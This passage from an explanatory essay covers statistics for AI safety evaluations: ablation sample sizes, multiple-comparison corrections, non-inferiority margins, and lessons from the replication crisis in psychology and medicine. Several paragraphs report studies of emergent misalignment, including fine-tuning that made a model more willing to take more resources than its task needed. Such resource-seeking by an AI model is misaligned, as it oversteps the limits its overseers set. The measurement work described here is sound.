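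The emergent misalignment results can mislead readers in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein count DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as inconsistent because its gap was significant with only one of the two seeds. But the published gaps and p-values imply that the difference between the seeds has a p-value of about 0.5, so the two runs may be consistent. Only two of the 12 open models met the standard of a significant gap with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B missed it because one p-value was 0.051.

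A related error is to conclude that a component does nothing because removing it makes no significant difference. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant result treat it as showing no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly say that the effect may exist but the study failed to find it.

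Comparing the two versions directly and reporting the interval for the difference avoids both errors. Latif and colleagues did this for their models trained with and without the anchor.

### Why ablations need more data than the main result

Researchers usually run an ablation on the same prompts as the main test, or on fewer to save money. But a component normally contributes only part of a method's gain, and smaller differences take more data to detect.

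Suppose the full method's true win rate against the baseline is 60%, and the rate without the component is 55%. Showing that the full method beats the baseline takes about 194 prompts, but showing that it beats the reduced version takes about 1,530, nearly eight times as many. Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed, and comparing two noisy win rates, instead of one with a fixed 50%, roughly doubles it again. The team could use fewer prompts by having the judge compare the two versions' answers directly. If the full method won 55% of those comparisons, about 780 prompts would be enough.

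A study needs even more answers to test whether a component helps one model more than another. Statisticians call this difference between two effects an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), another post on Gelman's blog, explains the arithmetic. With N answers in total and a standard deviation of σ, comparing the half with the component to the half without it gives a standard error of 2σ/√N. Splitting the answers between two models leaves four groups of N/4, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 4σ/√N. If that difference is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the study needs 4², or 16, times as many answers to detect it with the same power.

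The multiplier depends heavily on how much the effects differ:

| Effect in model A | Effect in model B | Average effect | Difference | Data needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same |

In the first row, a study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for the difference. If the estimated difference is significant, it will be more than three times too large on average. A paper that finds no overall gain but reports that its method "works on smaller models" may well be reporting one of these exaggerated differences.

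An ablation needs far fewer prompts when one component accounts for most of the improvement. If removing it lowered the win rate from 60% to 50%, about 385 prompts per version would be enough to detect the drop. The choice of loss in *SafeGrad* made such a large difference that a few dozen would have been enough. Many ablation tables instead show gains of a point or two for each of several components. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two win rates takes nearly 10,000 prompts per version, or about 5,000 if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5.

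## How should a paper with many benchmarks and comparisons weigh its evidence?

Safety training papers often compare several models with several rivals on several benchmarks, and the number of comparisons is the product of the three. Li and colleagues compared their dataset with two larger ones on nine benchmarks, using two models, for a total of 36 comparisons before any ablation. If none of the differences were real, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce nearly two significant results on average.

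The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. For m independent tests at the 0.05 level, it is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 34% for eight tests and 84% for 36. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, counts only false positives that favour the new drug. The probability of at least one of these is 2.5% with one outcome and about 22% with ten. It would be 60% with 36 comparisons.

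Tests within a paper are rarely independent, because they all evaluate the same trained model. A lucky training run can raise the model's scores on several benchmarks. False positives are then as common on average as they would be with independent tests, but they are concentrated in fewer papers.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If a paper reports 20 significant differences and one is false, the share of false discoveries is only 5%, but the paper still contains an error by the familywise standard.

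### Eight benchmarks, worked through

Suppose the team in the running example settles on one configuration and then tests it on eight new benchmarks, so choosing among configurations no longer inflates the scores. The new model does better on all eight. The table shows the p-values in order, with the threshold each must meet.

| p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
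| 0.004 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.00625 (pass) | 0.00625 (pass) | 0.00625 (pass) |
| 0.011 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 (pass) |
| 0.018 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.01875 (pass) |
| 0.030 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.025 |
| 0.042 | 0.05 (pass) | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.03125 |
| 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.0375 |
| 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.04375 |
| 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.05 |

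The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests to set the significance threshold for each one, and one result passes. The stricter threshold keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. Here the second p-value, 0.011, fails, so again one result passes. If it had been 0.007, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

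The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by eight. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Three results pass. A small change in one p-value can change whether several results pass. If the fifth p-value had been 0.031 instead of 0.042, it would have met its threshold of 0.03125, and all five would have passed, including the fourth, whose p-value of 0.030 exceeds its own threshold of 0.025.

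The right method depends on the claim. If the team wants to say "our method works on this particular benchmark" and chose that benchmark in advance, an uncorrected test is enough. If it wants to name the benchmarks that improved, with at most a 5% risk of naming even one wrongly, it needs Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a longer list of leads for further work, where a few mistakes do little harm. Its 5% limit applies to the average share of false findings over many studies, so the share in any one paper can be higher. To claim an improvement on every benchmark, the team needs all eight tests to pass, and they don't under any of these methods.

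Correcting for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect. A single test on 194 prompts has 80% power if the true win rate is 60%. Its power drops to 52% at the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests and to 34% at the threshold for 36. Getting back to 80% would take about 320 prompts per benchmark for eight tests and about 400 for 36. The number of prompts needed therefore rises much more slowly than the number of tests, but few safety benchmarks have extra prompts available.

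A team that sees its p-values before choosing a correction for multiple comparisons can pick the one that gives three findings instead of one. The FDA asks drug companies to choose their method before the trial. Language model researchers can do the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) chose their correction before they queried any model for *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

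### Close scores on a leaderboard

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Those three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, on a test with 14,042 questions.

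The result depends heavily on the method. The uncorrected p-values for the three gaps, calculated from the published accuracies, are about 0.02 to 0.03, so all eight gaps would be significant without correction or with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Chandrahas also had only each model's overall accuracy and had to treat the models' answers as independent samples. A paired test would be more sensitive, so the paper calls three an upper bound on the number of gaps that aren't significant. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, all three gaps would be significant even under Holm.

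The re-analysis is therefore weak evidence that these particular models are tied, but it is more informative about smaller tests. If gaps of about a point are borderline with 14,000 questions, gaps of that size can't support a ranking of nine models on a safety benchmark with 400 prompts.

Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, although the paper highlights only eight, because a correction should cover every comparison the researchers made. Readers of a safety paper usually can't tell how many comparisons its authors left out.

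### Fewer tests by design

Drug developers try to reduce the number of tests before they correct statistically for those that remain. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (E9, 1998), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, advises that a trial should generally have only one primary outcome, the measure that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main question. Researchers define this outcome exactly in the protocol and normally base the sample size on it. Redefining it after they know which patients received which treatment is almost always unacceptable.

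If the team in the example had named one benchmark as its primary outcome, that test would need no correction, and a p-value of 0.030 would be significant. But if the named benchmark were the one with a p-value of 0.21, the main claim would fail regardless of the results on the other seven.

The FDA sorts outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory families. Its limit on false positives covers the primary and secondary families together. Exploratory outcomes need no correction for multiple comparisons, because companies generally can't use them to support conclusions.

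Companies often test their outcomes in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 threshold, and continue only while the results are significant. Suppose the safety team had ranked its eight benchmarks by importance, and the p-values in that order began 0.018, 0.004, 0.042, 0.21 and 0.011. The first three results would count, including the 0.042, which is not significant under Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg. Testing would stop at the 0.21, so the 0.011 would not count. In a harsher example from the FDA, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the second does not count despite its p-value of 0.001. A fixed order therefore rewards researchers who can predict where their method will work.

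Combining several outcomes into one score also avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons. Heart disease trials commonly count the first heart attack, stroke or death as a single outcome. The FDA warns that such a score can mislead when the result comes mainly from the least important component, and asks for results on each component separately. In RENAAL, a trial in patients with diabetic kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling of a blood marker of kidney damage, and 29% were deaths. An average safety score has the same weakness, and HarmBench's copyright requests are an example.

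An average can also hide damage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and measured how its behaviour shifted on unrelated questions. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the share fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed.

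The largest of seven changes may be large partly by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had moved most. On the new self-interest questions, the fall was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. This was about two thirds of the fall in the preliminary run, which had served as an exploratory study, and it confirmed that run's main result.

### The case against routine correction

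Even specialists find this area unsettled. In *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, a response to the FDA's guidance, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) called the statistical practice "quite confused (and confusing!)".

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine correction in a 1990 paper, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Correction guards against the possibility that every difference is due to chance. Rothman argued that scientists study a world with regularities and seldom have reason to start by assuming this. In his view, stricter thresholds mostly make them miss real effects.

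If the method had no effect on any of the eight benchmarks and the tests were independent, the chance of five or more p-values below 0.05 would be about 1 in 65,000. So the method almost certainly does something, yet only one of the five results remains significant after Bonferroni correction. Correction also penalises thorough testing, because a p-value of 0.011 would be significant in a paper with one benchmark but not in a paper that reports the same result alongside seven others.

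Rothman's position is reasonable for a paper that shows every comparison and lets readers judge the whole set. It works badly when the abstract reports only the best result, since readers then can't tell how many comparisons that result was picked from.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed a different remedy in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They recommend a multilevel model, which estimates the effects on all the benchmarks together and pulls each estimate towards the average. In its simplest form:

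adjusted effect = w × observed effect + (1 − w) × average effect

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of each observed effect, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across benchmarks. Bonferroni applies a stricter significance threshold to every comparison without changing the estimates. A multilevel model pulls the estimates toward their mean, moving the extreme ones most, and moving them further when the data are noisy.

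Suppose each benchmark in the example has a standard error of 2 points. The p-values then correspond to improvements from 0.6 to 5.8 points, with an average of 3.6. These eight improvements vary slightly less than we would expect from noise alone if the true effect were the same on every benchmark. The results are therefore consistent with the method working equally well on all eight, including the one with a p-value of 0.77.

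If τ is 1 point, w is 0.2 and the adjusted improvements range from 3.0 to 4.0 points. Even the lowest has a 95% interval above zero (about 0.8 to 5.1). The largest improvement shrinks from 5.8 to 4.0, which also corrects for the exaggeration that tends to occur when a paper highlights its best benchmark.

The average has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it is five standard errors from zero. But that standard error covers only variation between prompts. If retraining also moved all eight scores together with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average would be about two standard errors from zero.

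A multilevel model also assumes that the benchmarks are broadly alike. With only eight benchmarks, the data can't determine τ well, and any value from zero to about 3 points would fit. Sometimes benchmarks clearly differ. For example, the method that won Chen and colleagues' search on one prompt injection benchmark made the model worse on another, and pulling those two results toward each other would have hidden the failure. Researchers can avoid hiding such failures by modelling benchmarks used for tuning separately from new ones, or by grouping benchmarks by type of harm.

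### "Safer and no less helpful"

Many safety papers claim that the new model is safer and no less helpful. This claim requires both tests to succeed, so the team can't choose whichever came out well. If one part of the claim is false, the team can wrongly make the claim only if the test of that part gives a false positive. ICH and the FDA therefore require no correction for multiple comparisons when a trial has to succeed on every primary outcome.

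Requiring two tests to both succeed lowers power. If each has 80% power and they are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time. With 90% power each, the joint power is 81%. The FDA doesn't let companies compensate by loosening the significance threshold to 0.06 or 0.07, and it advises caution about requiring more than two outcomes.

Papers most easily go wrong in the helpfulness part. Suppose the baseline gives helpful answers to 80 of 100 prompts and the new model to 79 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 10. A paper might still say that safety training did not affect helpfulness, because the difference is nowhere near significant (p = 0.86). ICH calls it "inappropriate" to conclude from a non-significant difference that a new treatment is no worse.

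A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers fix a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept, and the new model passes if:

(new score − old score) − 1.96 × standard error > −margin

In the example, the left side is −1 − 11.2, or −12.2 points, so the model fails the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points or even 10. In a larger test, a model might be both significantly worse and non-inferior. With 10,000 prompts per model and scores of 80% and 78.5%, the p-value is about 0.009, but the interval excludes any loss greater than 2.6 points, which is within either margin.

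Latif and colleagues' model lost half a point on 200 mathematics problems. If each model answered each problem once, Wang's rule of thumb gives an interval from about 4 points worse to 3 points better, so the result rules out a large loss of skill but not a moderate one. On XSTest, the interval for OpenAI's o1 put it at worst about 1 point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If OpenAI had set a non-inferiority margin of 2 points beforehand, o1 would have passed the test.

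The next table shows how many prompts per model are needed for 80% power when the baseline is 80% helpful and the models answer separate prompts. If both models answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about half as many prompts are enough.

| Margin | If the models are equally helpful | If the new model is truly 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 320 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 1,600 |
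| 3 points | 2,800 | 6,400 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 25,600 |

The last column matters because safety training often makes a model slightly less helpful. ICH warns that a sample size calculated by assuming two treatments are equally effective will be too small if the new one is slightly worse.

Careless measurement tends to obscure a real improvement in an ordinary test, but in a non-inferiority trial, ICH explains, many flaws make the treatments look alike and so favour the conclusion the researchers want. A helpfulness benchmark on which both models score nearly 100%, or a judge that calls most pairs a tie, will make almost any two models look equally helpful. A team can check for this by including a model it knows to be less helpful and confirming that the test detects the difference.

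### How to choose the margin

ICH defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference, and says it should be smaller than the benefit the existing treatment showed in earlier trials. For example, suppose an established method cuts the unsafe rate from 15% to 10%, and a team wants to show that a cheaper method is no worse. With a margin of 5 points, a method that left the rate at 15% could count as non-inferior.

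Regulators handle this with two margins, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers such designs. M1 is the whole benefit of the existing treatment, here 5 points. M2 is smaller and preserves a chosen share of that benefit. If the team wants to preserve half the benefit, M2 is 2.5 points. The test then needs about 2,300 prompts per method, assuming both have a true unsafe rate of 10%.

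Choosing what share of the effect to preserve is a value judgement that can't be made by statistics alone. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted meeting the M1 margin to be enough to show that a drug works. Margins have varied widely. In the 1990s, the FDA accepted a margin of 20 percentage points for some anti-infective drugs when the better drug worked in 70% to 79% of patients, while European regulators proposed 10 points for antibacterial drugs generally.

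The margin for helpfulness depends on how much helpfulness people would give up for the safety gain. A 3-point loss may be worth accepting if the unsafe rate falls from 15% to 2%, but not if it falls only to 14%. If each new model is allowed to be 2 points less helpful than the last, helpfulness can fall 10 points over five releases without any of them failing the test. Comparing every release with the original model prevents this.

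To show that a change has made no important difference in either direction, researchers can use an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to lie between −margin and +margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tests ways to make models cheaper to run, with a model judge scoring answers from 1 to 7. Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points before the main run. On 220 prompts, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits passed the test, and a 3-bit version failed.

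Equivalence tests also need enough statistical power. At the average noise level in Kaplan's study, a model identical to the original would almost always pass a test that used all 220 prompts, but it would pass only about 46% of the time on the 40 prompts for a single subject.

The later study of harmful medical advice also reports equivalence bounds, but Kaplan calculated them after the experiments. A margin of 5 percentage points had guided the planning without being fixed as a formal test. The paper therefore gives, for each comparison, the smallest margin that the data would support:

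| Comparison, on self-interest questions | Observed change | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on, 75% harmful data against none | −1.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen with reasoning off, 25% harmful data against none | −4.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Llama, correct medical advice against no fine-tuning | −2.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | −1.4 points | 6.4 points |

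None of the four changes was statistically significant. Reporting only this would have made them look equally reassuring, although the true change in three of them could be as large as 6 to 9 points. Reporting the smallest margin the data support lets readers apply their own standard, so calculating it after seeing the results is less of a problem than choosing a pass mark at that point.

Even the tightest bound applies only to the settings Kaplan tested. With its reasoning switched off, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful data gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the one trained on no harmful data.

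## Did larger samples and preregistration make psychology and medicine more reliable?

Since about 2005, researchers have found that many published results in psychology and medicine shrink or disappear when someone repeats the study. This became known as the replication crisis, and the main remedies were larger samples and preregistration. Researchers who adopted them now report fewer positive results, as one would expect if the remedies work. But other things changed at the same time, and some researchers preregistered vague plans or didn't follow the plans they had preregistered.

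### How many positive findings are true?

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

share true = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

R is the number of true hypotheses a field tests for every false one, 1 − β is statistical power, and α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05.

Suppose researchers test 1,200 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, so R is 0.2. With 20% power, they detect 40 of the 200. They also get 50 false positives from the 1,000 false hypotheses. Only 40 of their 90 positive findings, or 44%, are true.

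Ioannidis then added a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as findings, for example because they switched to a more favourable outcome after seeing the data. If u is 20%, 32 of the 160 missed effects become findings, and so do 190 of the 950 correct negative results. Of the 312 positive findings, 72 are then true, or 23%, in line with Ioannidis's estimate of about one in four for underpowered early clinical trials.

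Larger samples raise power, and researchers preregister mainly to reduce bias. For this example, the table shows how each remedy changes the share of positive findings that are true.

| | Bias of 20% | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% power | 23% | 44% |
| 80% power | 41% | 76% |

Larger samples can't make up for bias. Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that even without chance errors, the probability that a positive finding is true can't exceed R/(R + u). R is the odds, before the study, that the tested relationship is real, and u is the share of would-be negative results reported as positive because of bias. Here R and u are equal, so the limit is 50% whatever the sample size.

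Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they found his argument partly circular because, in their view, his model assumes so much bias that no study could provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples. But the 85% was for a good trial of a treatment that already had a 50% chance of working, so even that trial multiplied the odds by less than six. The formula is useful for seeing how power and bias combine, but it can't establish that most findings are false, because nobody knows the prior odds (R) or the amount of bias (u) for a whole field.

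### Low power and many significant results

Power is easier to estimate. In 2013, Katherine Button and colleagues took the combined effects from 49 neuroscience meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) as the true effects, then calculated how likely each of the 730 underlying studies was to detect them. The median power was 21%. The median for brain imaging studies was 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

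*Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and found several groups with very different power, which a single median doesn't show. Power was extremely low in meta-analyses that had found no effect. Larger samples wouldn't have helped if there was no effect to find, so including these studies makes the field's sample sizes look worse than they were.

Low statistical power was already a problem in the 1960s, when Jacob Cohen found that 70 studies in social psychology had an average power of 48% for medium-sized effects, according to *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (2017) put the average for recent papers at 60% in psychology, 57% in medicine and 44% in cognitive neuroscience.

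With power that low, a large share of studies should have found no significant effect, yet journals were full of significant results. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily researchers could produce such results. They simulated experiments with no true effect and 20 people per group, let an imaginary researcher make a few choices after seeing the data, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 0.05 level.

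| What the researcher could choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a non-significant test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to include gender in the analysis | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Each one looks harmless, but together they make a false positive more likely than not.

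They also ran a real experiment. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). The short version of the report omitted a third song, many other questions, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. Without adjusting for the age of each student's father, the p-value was 0.33.

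The simulated rate of 61% applies only to someone who uses all four freedoms when studying an effect that doesn't exist, so it isn't an estimate for psychology as a whole. But the practices were common. In a survey that the paper cites, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at the results before deciding when to stop collecting data. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they and many colleagues had dropped measures or participants to reach significance, and that everyone thought this was "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

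### One hundred studies, repeated

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original researchers to review the replication plans, and registered those plans publicly.

Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the replications in cognitive psychology succeeded (21 of 42), but about a quarter of those in social psychology did (14 of 55).

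The 36% success rate shows that the original results were badly exaggerated, but not how many were false. The replications had an average power of 92% only if the original effect sizes were right. If every effect were real but half as large as the original study reported, a replication designed for 92% power would reach significance only about 39% of the time. The success rate would also be about 36% if a little over a third of the original findings were exactly right and the rest were false.

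*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) later found the same pattern across the social sciences. The project retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual significance test, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Across 13 definitions of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether an effect is real.

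Replication rates did not change significantly with the year of publication. This is only weak evidence that larger samples and preregistration don't help, because preregistration was uncommon in most of the social sciences for much of that period.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted preregistration earlier than psychology. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers state a trial's primary and secondary outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

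| Year of publication | Registered before publication | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | None of 30 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | All 25 | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have looked successful, not far below the 57% among the earlier trials.

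But this is a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, and other things changed between them. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out more frequent comparison with existing drugs as an explanation, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). They say their data can't show that registration caused the decline.

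Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before publication, so a trial could be registered years after its first patient enrolled. The trials were also not all independent, since ten of the 25 came from four research programmes, and none of those ten found a benefit.

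A drop in positive results doesn't prove greater accuracy either, since a trial can miss a real benefit. Evidence from very large trials helps in interpreting the drop because they have less chance error. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined 120 very large trials, of which only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Smaller trials that came before a very large one tended to have more favourable results than it did, as would be expected if early, smaller trials exaggerate benefits. But when later small trials were included, the smaller trials agreed on average with the very large ones, so small trials in medicine are not uniformly misleading.

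### Registered reports

Some psychology journals went further than preregistration and introduced registered reports, for which the journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect data. The researchers then have little reason to search for a significant result, and the journal can't reject the paper for lacking one.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

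The 96% rate of positive results is suspicious even without the comparison to 44%. If psychologists had 60% power and tested only true hypotheses, they would get positive results 60% of the time. Scheel also points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that such a high rate is inconsistent with such low power. The 44% rate is much more plausible, because a field with 80% power in which half the hypotheses were true would have a rate of about 43%.

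But part of the gap between 44% and 96% probably comes from differences in the hypotheses, because researchers chose which kind of paper to write. Those who expect a negative result gain more from a guarantee of publication. Many early registered reports also repeated published studies, and people often choose to repeat a finding because they doubt it. In one early collection, described in *Registered Reports*, the successful proposals were all replications that reviewers judged faithful and high-powered.

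Preregistration may do less when a journal has not accepted the study in advance. The psychologist Luke Conway, a critic of the movement, cites a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had a median of 216 participants, against 116 for the others, and 55% had a power analysis, against 23%.

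This result doesn't fit well with the view that preregistration prevents selective analysis, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. For the others, they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that nobody had much reason to analyze selectively. Plausibly, preregistration prompts researchers to plan larger studies, while a journal's promise to publish does more than preregistration to get negative results published.

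### Plans that researchers don't follow

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the finished paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every outcome they had specified and to declare any changes.

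Fifty-eight of the 67 trials broke the standard. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

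Replacing or adding outcomes in this way is called outcome switching. *COMPare* counted any undeclared change, whether or not it affected a trial's conclusion, so its count of 58 trials is not a count of false findings. But switching often favours significant outcomes. It did so in half of the trials examined by eight studies, according to an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite. Without registration, these changes would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

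Psychology has similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 checks of papers from 2024 and 2025 in a leading journal. Fifty involved a preregistered study. The researchers had departed from their plan in 42 of those 50, and they disclosed none of the departures in 17 of the 42.

Many plans also left out important details. More than 90% named the primary outcome, the sample size and the statistical model. Only just over half listed the control variables, fewer than half explained how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than 10% specified a correction for multiple comparisons. A plan with no list of control variables would not have prevented the Beatles study's result, which depended on adjusting for the father's age.

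In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated them in 86% of attempts, and they credited large samples, preregistration and open methods. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors were concerned, among other things, that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its central claim, despite saying it had, and had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data.

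The retraction removed what had looked like the most direct evidence that these practices produce replicable findings, though it doesn't show that the 16 effects are false. That evidence was already limited because the study had no comparison group of laboratories following their usual practices.

### What a plan can't repair

Some critics think the reforms address the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model corresponds closely to a theory. If the theory is too loose to imply a particular result, fixing the analysis in advance won't make the result more informative. They also saw little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

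In a companion to the Beatles study, Simmons and colleagues asked 30 students how old they felt, on a scale from "very young" to "very old", and found that those who had just heard a children's song felt older (p = 0.033). With a careful preregistration and 3,000 students, the researchers could have found out whether the song really changes the answers, but they still would not know whether the question measures anything important about how people experience age, or why a song should affect it.

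In *The Replication Crisis in Psychology*, Nielsen (2026) traces the crisis to theory, history and institutions as well as methods. In *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Haeffel (2022) finds it implausible that nearly all of the field's hypotheses are correct, and wants researchers to make predictions that could fail.

Defenders such as the psychologist Daniel Lakens answer that preregistration has a narrower purpose. It lets readers judge how severely a study tested its claim, meaning how likely the study was to contradict the claim if the claim was false. A vague theory can pass almost any test, but readers can see this more easily when the prediction was recorded in advance. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but in making it, defenders concede that a preregistered study can be a fair test of an uninteresting claim, and that readers shouldn't treat preregistration as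 a mark of quality in itself.

Conway (2026), in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, accepts that preregistration has a small role in quality control but objects to colleagues who dismiss hundreds of older studies because nobody preregistered them. Conway also doubts that there was a crisis serious enough to justify the reforms. That doubt is hard to reconcile with two large projects in which average or median effects fell by half or more. But the objection to dismissing all the older studies has some merit, because if true effects are often about half as large as the published ones, many old findings are exaggerated but not worthless.

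### The cost of another attempt

Collecting new data from people is slow and expensive, which gives medical researchers and psychologists a protection against selective reporting that they didn't have to design. Kaplan and Irvin included only trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year, and the typical trial in their later group took eight years from first funding to publication. At that rate, one trial costs at least $4 million. No team could run 12 such trials and report only the best, and patients, hospitals and ethics committees would know about any trial that was discarded.

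Psychology experiments are much cheaper, but each new attempt still needs new participants. Much of the flexibility that Simmons and colleagues described therefore comes from analysing one dataset in several ways or adding a few more participants.

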